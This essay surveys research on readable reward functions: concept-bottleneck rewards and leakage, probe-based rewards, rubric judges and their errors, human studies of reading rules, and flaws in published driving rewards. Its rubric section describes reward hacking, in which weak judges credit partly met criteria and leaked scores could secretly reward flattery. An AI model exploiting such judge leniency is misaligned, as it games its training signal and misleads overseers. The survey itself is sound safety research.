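Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, score a reply to a prompt as

reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

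The ten c's are scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. A second network computes the weights, the w's, from the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a chemistry question than in a request for a poem. The design adapts the concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts that people can understand and then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

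The final sum is as readable as the driving formula. The concept scores come from a neural network that processes a language model's internal representation of the prompt and reply. To train it, Laguna and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label which of two replies was more honest, more coherent and so on. (Their overview figure describes these labels as "human-annotated concept scores from an LLM judge".) The term called "honesty" therefore predicts how GPT-4o would judge honesty.

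One study compared several ways of choosing which concept labels to collect. One method raised the accuracy of the concept scores fastest, but accuracy at predicting the preferred reply stayed about the same under all of them. A reward can therefore predict preferences about as well with less accurate concept scores, so its success at prediction is poor evidence that its terms measure the concepts they are named after.

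### Concept leakage

A concept score can also agree with its label nearly everywhere and still carry information that the label doesn't. Suppose a model must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is this a 3" and "is this a 4". The true labels can't distinguish a 5 from a 6, since both get "no" twice, but a network outputs fractions. If it tends to score a 5 at 0.04 and a 6 at 0.01 for "is this a 3", the next stage can use that difference to separate odd from even, even though any reader would take both scores for "no". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues exposed this kind of leakage with these two concepts.

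*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states the condition precisely. Let C be the true concept label, Ĉ the model's score for it, and Y the final answer. The score leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

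*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses two yes-or-no concepts in its simplest demonstration, with an answer that is "yes" if either concept is present. The researchers trained the concept scores and the final answer together, minimising λ × (concept error) + (answer error). With λ at 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the final answer more closely than they followed the concept. With λ at 1, they still carried extra structure. This leakage disappeared when the researchers trained the two stages separately and rounded each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on.

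Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes, including a list of concepts that omits something the task depends on. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so training may encode clues about spread in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly alter those clues too.

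The reward of Laguna and colleagues has several of these risk factors. Its scores are continuous, it is trained jointly on concepts and preferences with equal weight by default, and its ten concepts are unlikely to cover everything that makes people prefer one reply to another. If raters like replies that agree with them, joint training could encode agreement in the "helpfulness" score, because no concept covers it. An inspector would then approve a large weight on helpfulness without knowing that it also rewards flattery. Their main results cover concept accuracy and preference accuracy, and neither would reveal this problem.

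Direct measurements of leakage come from image models. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed it for four designs as the extra information about the answer that the concept scores contained beyond the true concept values. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.0523, and a version with probabilistic concepts scored highest, at 0.1084, though each figure comes from a single training run. A fourth design scored only 0.0017 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so an inspector who looked only for low leakage would have picked the model whose concepts matter least.

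*In Defense of Information Leakage* points out that removing leakage, by forcing a model to answer from its concepts alone, can make the answers substantially worse. For a reward, that would mean cleaner terms but a poorer match to people's preferences. If the concept list is incomplete, adding the missing concept seems better than preventing the network from using it.

### A model's internal features as rewards

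In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) compute the terms of a reward from a language model's internal activity in order to reduce hallucinations, false claims that the model presents as fact. They train probes, small models that read this activity and output the probability that some property is present. When one probe flags a claim as probably false, the language model must reconsider it and may retract or correct it. Other probes then supply the reward by estimating whether the retraction or correction dealt with the problem.

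The full reward multiplies three terms: whether the text is legible, whether it is on topic, and the probe's probability. The original language model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, evaluates the first two. The probe was trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search. Using the probe cost about one-ninetieth of what calling Gemini for every reward would have.

The researchers found the probes well calibrated, meaning that a prediction of 80% was right about 80% of the time. They report that the final system was 58% less likely to hallucinate. Ten of those percentage points came from the trained model's own writing, and the rest from flagging and repairing claims as it wrote. Because a model can also reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims, they checked whether this had happened. Without the inserted repairs, the trained model averaged 63.4 checkable claims per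 answer, compared with 63.6 before training.

This is better evidence that a term measures what its name says than most learned rewards have, because optimising the term changed what it was supposed to measure. The probes also ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not alter the activity they depend on. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final count. If it wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the probe will learn the mistake and the evaluation will repeat it, unless Prasad and colleagues caught it in the samples they audited by hand.

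### Rubrics and the models that apply them

The most readable rewards of all are written in English. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer and gives each a weight. A language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each one. With positive weights, the reward is

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where g is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if it doesn't. A reader sees the criteria and the weights, while the agent trains on the g's. The function it optimises is the text together with the judge, and replacing the judge changes the reward without changing a word. The same goes for a written principle, such as "prefer the less harmful reply", when a model applies it.

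In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this change. They gave several judges the same rubrics and the same answers to medical and science questions, then compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and common choice, disagreed with the majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on about 8% of criteria in each field. Qwen3-30B-A3B disagreed on 38% of medical criteria. In nearly all of those cases, it marked a criterion as met when the majority had not.

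*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) notes that a judge that accepts answers that fail the rubric can reinforce them, while one that rejects answers that pass may only slow learning. The paper measures neither effect.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 cases from training in which the judge credited a criterion that all three reference models rejected. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic or named a related idea but did not make the required point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions for both. So an inspector who reads the criterion "states that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy and explains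 why" should expect some answers to earn full credit without the explanation.

Judges also respond to parts of a rubric that shouldn't affect their judgment. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "poor", but kept the descriptions the same. They then converted the scores back to the original numbering. They also ran the original scale twice as a baseline, because judges don't always give the same score twice. On a ten-point scale, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 95.6% of the time when the original scale was repeated, but only 62.3% of the time when it was reversed. Across seven judges and five sets of test material, agreement was more than two percentage points below the baseline in 30 of 35 combinations. Some drops were small, such as GPT-5.4's from 86.2% to 81.9% on summaries.

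The opposite failure is missing a change that matters. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Edits to format, tone or word order left the verdict unchanged 94.5% of the time, as they should. Edits that made a claim overreach, according to human annotators, changed the verdict only 31.9% of the time. Judges detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" in just 21% of cases. The seven were among their makers' lighter models, and even the best missed more than 40% of the overreaching edits.

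If the judge gives one overall verdict, the written criteria may not determine it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four judges rated answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. The five ratings left between 26% and 90% of the variation in the overall verdict unexplained, depending on the judge and its settings. Adding up the criteria in code, as in the formula above, avoids that problem. It doesn't fix the high correlation between ratings on different criteria, which was above 0.93 for most pairs. When two terms are that closely correlated, shifting weight from "completeness" to "style" barely changes the reward, even if it seems to reflect a change in the designer's priorities.

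Two studies, however, found that the judge usually agreed with humans. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge agreed with human annotators, two of the study's authors, on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists scored the behaviour of AI agents without seeing the judge's scores, and human and judge scores matched exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they differed, the judge most often gave full credit for a criterion that the psychologists considered partly met, which is consistent with the most common error in the medical and science data.

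It is less clear how much the choice of judge matters compared with the rubric's text. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) varied both and found that the content of the rubric affected strictness more than the judge model did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that switching models could shift leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points when judges marked answers as accurate or inaccurate. The results may differ because a detailed checklist leaves the judge less to decide than a bare question about accuracy does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is consistent with this explanation, since its judges came closest to human raters where the criterion described something visible in the text, and fell short where it seemed to rest on the raters' conventions, such as how good an essay is for a language learner.

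A disagreement can also arise without the judge making a mistake. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that many criteria allow more than one reasonable reading. An inspector may be confident in a reading of such a criterion that neither the judge nor the next inspector shares.

### Testing what a name refers to

An inspector can't tell by reading a reward whether its terms measure what they name, because the text is the same either way. The inspector has to run the term on chosen cases, and the most useful are those where the measurement wouldn't match the name. For the collision count, these include hitting a pothole at speed, pushing slowly against a pedestrian and running with a disconnected sensor.

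Chen and colleagues recommend testing a term with both relevant and irrelevant edits, since either test alone is easy to pass. A term that always outputs 0.5 passes every test with irrelevant edits, and one whose output changes with every edit also changes with the relevant ones. For "honesty", the inspector could reword a truthful reply, which should leave the score unchanged, then make one statement in it false, which should lower the score. If a language model is the judge, running it twice on the unedited case, as Kim and colleagues did, shows how much the score changes from noise alone.

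Concept scores need a further test for leakage. One option is to round the scores to yes or no and measure how much accuracy the reward loses. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's scores, using the concepts least related to the answer. If the classifier trained on the scores does better, the scores contain extra information. However, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which ran similar tests on bird-classification models, cautions that part of one such gap may come from differences in how the classifiers were trained.

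Rubrics are easier to repair. A designer can split "states the risk and explains why" into two criteria, so that an answer that does only one earns half the credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further by having a program check a value extracted from the answer, such as a time or a position in an image, instead of relying on a model to judge whether the answer is right. This works for facts such as a date of birth, but not for qualities such as tact.

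All these tests require someone to know the right answer for each case. Chen and colleagues had three people label every edit before using it to test a judge. One kind of edit was meant to describe something in the sentence more precisely without changing the claim. The annotators agreed only 40% of the time on whether the new sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed, and the researchers dropped those edits from the test.

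## How accurately people judge rules and rewards they can read

Even if every term in a reward measures what its name suggests, an inspector still has to work out from the symbols whether the whole expression rewards the right behaviour. Researchers seldom check whether people can do this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic specifications. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support. None included an experiment in which anyone but its own authors tried to interpret a specification.

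### Does this rule guarantee a win?

Siu, Leahy and Mann then ran such an experiment with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and some were researchers in formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic. Each person judged 30 of 60 cases. A case showed a grid and a rule that limited how the blue team could move. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home, and on some grids it also had to avoid stationary red opponents. Participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. They could answer that the rule was valid, that it was invalid because it allowed blue to lose, or that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it.

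Judging whether a rule guarantees a win is harder than it sounds. An invented rule might have two parts, "at some point between steps 0 and 20, blue is on the flag's square" and "at some point between steps 0 and 30, blue is in the home region". If blue starts at home, it satisfies the second part at step 0, so it can walk to the flag and stay there until the game ends. The rule permits a win without guaranteeing one, so the correct answer is "invalid". A reader can miss this because it is natural to picture blue running to the flag and back.

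On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly (45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points). Picking one of the three answers at random would average 33%. But half of the 60 rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would average 50%.

The participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people tended to say afterwards that they preferred the text. This result rules out the simplest explanation for the low scores, that people had forgotten what the symbols meant. Complexity had no significant effect either, whether measured by the number of symbols (17 to 49) or by the depth of nesting. This is only weak evidence that length doesn't reduce accuracy, because even the longest rules were short compared with what a real mobile robot needs, and Siu,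 Leahy and Mann noticed a slight trend towards more errors on the complex ones.

Participants erred towards approving rules. They judged valid rules correctly more often than not (d = 0.82, where d is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and anything beyond 0.8 usually counts as large). On rules that allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right (d = −1.12). Siu, Leahy and Mann call this an affirmation bias. They suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, which would lead someone to approve the invented rule above. This is the worse direction for an inspector to err in, because inspection is meant to catch bad rules.

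Thirteen of the 62 participants counted as familiar with formal methods, after the researchers lowered some self-ratings that didn't fit the person's own explanation. Familiarity went with high confidence but only weakly with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28). Across all 62 people, confidence was very slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones (d = 0.09). Among the 13, the difference was not significant, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest one. These data give no reason to think that an expert's confidence would help anyone decide which judgments to recheck.

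A rule of this kind sorts plans into allowed and forbidden, while a reward function scores them. The participant therefore has to consider every plan the rule allows. Someone inspecting a reward function could ignore most bad plans if they clearly scored poorly, but finding that out would require adding up numbers over many steps, which nobody had to do in the flag game. It isn't obvious which task is easier, so we can infer little about rewards from the 45% figure. The habit of stopping at the first good plan seems more likely to carry over, because both tasks require looking for behaviour that fits the symbols but defeats their purpose.

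### Making people show their work

If people stop looking too early, having to produce examples might help them. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tested this in a 2024 sequel, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, with 55 adults, only seven of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. In a similar game, each participant judged ten cases as valid or invalid.

One group answered "valid" or "invalid" directly. The other two groups first had to draw routes for the blue agent that obeyed the rule. They had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the rule.

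| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% (standard deviation 15 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Every group did better than chance, and the differences between groups were not significant. Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent and raised accuracy by a few points at most. These figures exclude eight people whom the researchers classified as having given up. The 65% is not evidence of an improvement on the earlier 45%, because guessing is right much more often with two possible answers than with three.

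Drawing three winning routes could not establish that a rule was valid, because an invalid rule can also allow wins. When the rule was invalid, wrong answers came with rule-obeying routes more often than right answers did. The participants who drew these routes but answered wrongly had understood the rule well enough to follow it, but missed that it also allowed a loss. Others had not understood the rule that well. In the group without the software check, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate.

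One participant described a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot couldn't get caught, the participant checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues don't report how well this worked, but they suggest training people to look for such edge cases or having software generate them.

The affirmation bias did not clearly reappear in 2024, when a rule's validity had no significant effect on accuracy. The evidence for the bias therefore comes mainly from the 2023 experiment, with some support from older work. Siu, Leahy and Mann cite similar findings by Vinter for Z, another specification language. They also reanalysed data in which people judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except one, which involved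 sequences that broke the formula.

### Misreading the symbols

Those data came from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of a more basic source of error. Two of the researchers had attended a research talk on robot planning that opened with a short introduction to temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in it. To find out how common such mistakes were, the team gave translation exercises to students on a logic course and to researchers who had used the logic before.

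| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Inspection mostly requires the first skill, and Greenman and colleagues say that people generally did well at it. The errors they found often involved small, familiar words. The formula "Red until Green", for a panel of coloured lights, requires the green light to come on eventually, but about half of the 2021 students accepted that red could stay on forever without green ever coming on. Some people also thought that red had to go off when green came on, which the formula doesn't require. People also often misread formulas with no "always" in front. "If red is on, then red is on three steps later" applies only to the first moment, but many people read it as holding at every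 moment.

The error rates overstate how often people misread ordinary formulas, because the researchers chose the questions that had produced the most misconceptions in an earlier round. But some correct translations may hide a misunderstanding. A person can turn "Red until Green" into "red is on until green is on" without having a view on whether green must come on. The researchers therefore added questions about particular sequences of lights, which people cannot answer by copying the words. Forward simulation, the test that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, has the same advantage for testing whether a reviewer has understood a reward function.

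These misreadings matter for reward machines and for reward programs that refer to earlier events. They matter less for formulas like the driving one, which has no "until" and applies at every step by definition. A reader of a reward might make the opposite mistake and take "+1 at the goal" for a one-time reward when the agent collects it on every step it spends there.

People make more mistakes about a notation when the questions go beyond what its symbols mean. Siu, Leahy and Mann describe a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer of students on a specification course. The students were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, 79% of the time about logical implications, and 63% of the time about operations that the specification left incomplete.

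### Choosing between two reward functions

The experiment closest to an inspector's job used actual reward functions. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) recruited 11 people who had done research in reinforcement learning. The participants worked with a small game in which an agent moves around a 4×4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it ate on the previous one. It cannot eat while it is thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its task is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible.

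Participants learned the rules and played the game themselves. They then saw 12 recorded runs, ranked from best to worst by someone they understood to be a domain expert. Next, they had to choose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences. They made four such choices under each of three conditions. In one condition they had only the reward functions and the ranked recordings. In another they also saw an alignment score, which measures how closely each reward function's ranking of the recordings agrees with the expert's. In the last they saw the score and a chart of the two rankings.

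The researchers counted a choice as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the task than agents trained on the other. They trained the agents with three standard learning algorithms and a range of settings so that the answer wouldn't depend on one lucky run.

Participants chose correctly 65% of the time with the rewards alone, 93% with the alignment score, and 95% with the score and the chart. Guessing would give 50%, and six of the 11 participants did no better than that without the score. One participant wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Six people took more time without the score and still chose less accurately.

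Eleven people making four choices each gives a small sample of about 44 choices per condition, so the 65% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. Muslimani and colleagues still found the gap between 65% and 93% statistically significant. But the "expert" ranking came from the same task performance measure that later determined which choice was correct. A real expert would make mistakes, so the score would probably help less in practice. Ranking the recordings also takes time, which the experiment didn't count.

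The 65% may overstate how accurately people judge by unaided inspection, because participants could watch the ranked recordings in every condition. In principle, they could have added up each reward over each recording by hand, though the participant who pointed this out said it would be very hard and time-consuming.

### One number out of four

A pair of reward functions from the experiment shows the difficulty participants faced. Each consists of four numbers, which appear from their values to be the rewards for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

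| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −5 | −5 |
| Only hungry | 0 | 1.5 |
| Only thirsty | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Average steps without hunger, after training | 31.6 | 1.2 |

Few reward functions could be easier to read than A and B. Both rank the four situations in the same sensible order, with the highest reward for an agent that is neither hungry nor thirsty, and they differ in only one number. Yet agents trained on A spent about 32 of the 200 steps without hunger, while agents trained on B almost never ate. The best possible policy averages about 96 steps without hunger.

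The likely reason is that B gives an agent a positive average reward for never leaving the water. An agent that stays there goes ten steps on average before it gets thirsty, and then it drinks, so it is thirsty on about one step in eleven. Its average reward per step is −5/11, or about −0.45, under A and (10 × 1.5 − 5)/11, or about +0.91, under B. Eating would earn more under either reward, but under B an agent that is still learning can easily get stuck by the water.

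The whole experiment has the same weakness. In all 12 pairs that Muslimani and colleagues list, the better reward gives the lower number to being only hungry. A participant who noticed this could have answered every question correctly. Three participants made no mistakes with the rewards alone. Someone guessing would get all four questions right only one time in sixteen, so luck is unlikely to explain all three results. These participants may have noticed the pattern or a similar one.

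Most of these reinforcement learning researchers missed a flaw in one of only four numbers, which suggests that flaws in a tree with 17 leaves would also be hard to find. But a reviewer with a checklist might have caught it by asking, for each number, whether the agent could keep earning reward from it without doing the task. The experiment tested one kind of flaw many times, so it doesn't show how well people would find other kinds.

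There are two further objections to the choice of pairs. First, the researchers deliberately picked rewards that differed in scale or range, which makes them harder to compare by eye. But they took these rewards from a collection that people had written for this game, and from rescaled versions of those, so the flaws are of a kind that designers produce. Second, one of the 12 pairs was nearly a tie, with averages of 39.1 and 30.8 and standard deviations of around 40, so it seems harsh to mark a participant wrong for preferring the one with the lower average.

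### Showing something other than the formula

Sanneman and Shah anticipated this difficulty in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). They describe showing people the full reward function as perhaps the most direct and complete way to explain it. But they warn that a long list of features may be too much to think about at once, that some features mean nothing to people, and that even a person who understands every feature and weight may be unable to turn them into a plan. Only the last problem can explain the hungry-and-thirsty results, because those rewards have just four numbers and their features are in plain English.

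Sanneman and Shah sort the alternatives into two groups. Methods in the first group still describe the reward's features, but show only the most important ones or combine several into a broader concept. Methods in the second group show behaviour, such as the best and worst runs according to the reward, or what the agent does in situations where a wrong action would greatly reduce its reward. Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of features to work better for simple tasks and demonstrations of behaviour for complicated ones.

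They also proposed four ways to test whether a person understands a reward:

- The person describes in their own words how the agent makes decisions.
- The person picks the relevant features from a list and gives each a weight.
- The person chooses the best of several runs.
- The person produces the best run they can.

The last test has a simple score. If R* is the return of the best possible run and Rₕ is the return of the person's run, the score is

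1 − (R* − Rₕ) / R*

A person whose run earns 15 when the best run earns 20 scores 0.75. When the reward is printed on the page, the first two tests are close to a copying exercise, because anyone can read off the driving formula that it contains distance and collisions. The other two require the person to work out what the reward favours, which is what an inspector needs to know. A researcher who reports that people "understood" a reward should therefore say which kind of test those people passed.

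Showing people more than the reward formula doesn't always help. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested how well 124 people understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps, a reward decomposition drawn as bars, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

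People's own impressions don't show which explanation works, either. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Kandul and colleagues of experiments on explainable AI, in which people often performed very poorly while reporting more understanding and trust. Participants in the flag game similarly preferred English text, though it didn't make them more accurate.

### Would professional reviewers do better?

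A professional reviewer would have advantages that these participants lacked. Those in the first flag experiment were new to the game and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. A reviewer usually knows the task, can spend days on it and ask a colleague, and may lose their job over a serious mistake. For reasons like these, the accuracy figures should not be applied to real robots, and Siu, Leahy and Mann do not apply them that way.

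But the experiments also removed the hardest part of the job by telling participants the exact goals, which were for Blue to win and for the agent to avoid hunger. A person reviewing the reward for a real car has to decide what good driving is while judging whether the formula rewards it. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people struggle to check such simple intentions, they will probably do worse with complicated ones. That isn't certain if reviewers have more time and better tools, but the artificial setting did make the participants' task easier in this respect.

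Training in the notation should help people avoid misreadings. When reading formulas, the researchers tested by Greenman and colleagues made about a third fewer errors than the 2021 students. Training may help less with finding failures. Siu, Leahy and Mann report that in Vinter's experiments, years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In the same experiments, short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Siu, Leahy and Mann think that auditors or quality-assurance staff, whose job is to look for broken rules, might do better than people who write rules, but none of these experiments tested such a group.

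Muslimani and colleagues' result applies most directly because their participants were reinforcement learning researchers, the people who would review a reward function. Six of the 11 performed at or below chance on very short rewards, even with recordings to consult. Three made no mistakes, and it would be useful to know whether they could repeat that with a different game. If they could, an organisation might select reviewers by testing them on rewards with known flaws, which would be a better guide than their qualifications or confidence.

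It is harder to predict how the affirmation bias would affect reviewers in a company, who may see far fewer bad rewards than the participants did. They might drift into approving everything, or become suspicious after one memorable failure. Siu, Leahy and Mann leave this open. They suggest, among other things, showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, so that nobody can simply say yes. The participants who compared two rewards were already doing roughly this, and without the alignment score they still chose the worse one about a third of the time.

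## What a reward expression implies over a whole course of action

The hunger-and-thirst rewards were hard to judge because their four numbers apply to one step at a time, while an agent collects them over 200 steps.

A reward function ranks trajectories by their returns, and this ranking is its preference ordering. To find out what a reward encourages, an inspector has to work out this ordering from the expression, which takes arithmetic as well as reading.

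### Three ways a one-kilometre trip can go

The driving reward adds 0.01 per metre of progress and subtracts c per collision. Suppose a trip is 1 km long, a collision ends it, and there is no discounting.

| Trip | Progress | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1,000 m | 10 |
| Stays parked | 0 m | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 m | 5 − c |

With c = 3, driving halfway and crashing returns 2, so the reward ranks it above leaving the car parked. This is hard to see from the formula because the collision penalty is 300 times the reward for a metre of progress, which looks severe if the reader forgets that the car has covered 500 metres.

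Raising c from 4.9 to 5.1 lowers the crash's return from 0.1 to −0.1 and reverses the choice. The threshold of 5 is not in the formula because it depends on the length of the trip. On a 10 km trip, a crash halfway returns 50 − c, so the threshold is 50.

A reader can use the same sums to check whether a drive with a collision always scores below a drive without one, which a glance at the formula could not show. At c = 5.1 it does not, because a car that crashes 50 metres short of its destination scores 9.5 − 5.1 = 4.4 and a parked car scores 0. For one-kilometre trips that end at the first collision, a drive with a collision always scores lower when c is above 10.

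Even with c = 3, a car that can drive safely gets a higher return from arriving, which returns 10, than from crashing. The bad ranking matters when arrival is uncertain, for example in thick fog, when a sensible driver would stay at home.

### The collision rate a reward accepts

In fog the car faces a gamble, and a reward function ranks gambles too, by their average return. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which this gamble is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

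0 = 10p + (1 − p)(5 − c)

Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = (c − 5)/10, which is the number of successful trips per crash. Each successful trip covers 1 km and each crash adds half a kilometre, so at the indifference point the car drives

(c − 5)/10 + 0.5 = c/10 km per collision.

A shorter calculation gives the same answer. Each kilometre adds 10 to the reward and a collision subtracts c, so driving c/10 km offsets one collision.

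| c | Driving is worth it if the car has no more than one collision every |
|---|---|
| 5.1 | 510 m |
| 100 | 10 km |
| 20,000 | 2,000 km |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 km |

A designer who would tolerate one collision per 100,000 km therefore needs c = 1,000,000. That number looks like a typing error next to a reward of 0.01 per metre, and a reviewer might well ask for a smaller one. The setting c = 5.1 passed the comparison between a certain crash and staying parked, but it lets a car break even while hitting something every 510 metres.

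### Published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did these calculations for other researchers' published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning conferences and journals, and studied ten in detail. One of the ten used a task in which collisions appeared impossible. Of the other nine rewards, seven ranked crashing halfway through the trip above staying parked.

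The other two failed the test of indifference points. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's ordinary rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards had its indifference point at about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' rate.

Five of the nine give an idea of the numbers:

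| Published reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, from the paper introducing that driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, city driving | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| A roundabout task | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through crowds | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

All of these rewards are short enough to read in a minute. CIRL's subtracts 100 for hitting a pedestrian and adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second. At 60 km/h the speed term adds 600 per second, so a sixth of a second of driving offsets the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. A reader can understand both terms and still overestimate the penalty, because it applies once per collision while the speed term applies at every time step.

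The CARLA reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and gives collision damage a weight of 0.00002. If damage runs from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues describe it, wrecking the car cancels out the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. A reader could at least notice that the damage weight is small.

The intersection reward is harder to fault by eye. It gives +1 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second, so the collision penalty is ten times the reward for success. However, a car that waits until the 20-second time limit loses 1, while a successful crossing takes about four seconds and nets 0.8. Putting these returns into the indifference equation gives p = 0.835, so setting off has a higher expected return than waiting even if about one crossing in six ends in a crash.

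People can also make mistakes when they calculate returns. For the LeTS-Drive crash, the appendix to Knox and colleagues' paper gives a return of −515.71, which is the formula's result for a collision at zero speed. At the speed they say they assumed (40 metres in 29.6 seconds), the return is about −2,342. That value reproduces the indifference point they report, so the mistake seems to be confined to the printed return.

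Experts wrote these rewards and peer reviewers passed the papers, yet multiplication and addition were enough to find the faults. The evidence has limits, though. Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and route lengths, although they expect other reasonable choices to leave the broad pattern intact. The cars existed only in simulation, and one of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Most of the papers also judged their agents by measures other than return, so the designers may never have intended the reward to capture everything they wanted.

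One argument for a lenient collision penalty is that an agent that drives badly at first and is penalized realistically for every crash may correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The small penalty is then a training aid, and designers still write down the true one, which an inspector can check.

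### Eight sanity checks

The comparison with a parked car and the indifference point are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward function.

| Check | What the checker needs besides the formula |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping: does it reward a way of acting instead of an outcome? | A view of which outcomes matter |
| Preference ordering: does it rank two trajectories as people do? | Two trajectories on which people clearly agree |
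| Risk tolerance: where is its indifference point? | Three trajectories and an acceptable level of risk |
| Learnable loopholes: does it encourage bad behaviour seen in trained agents? | A trained agent |
| Missing attributes: does it ignore an outcome people care about? | A list of what people care about |
| Redundant attributes: do two terms count the same outcome? | Knowledge of what each term measures |
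| Trial-and-error design: did designers tune it until an agent behaved well? | The history of the reward |
| Incomplete specification: is part of the problem undescribed? | The discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode |

Failing any of the first four checks means there is a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning. Every check in the table requires information beyond the formula.

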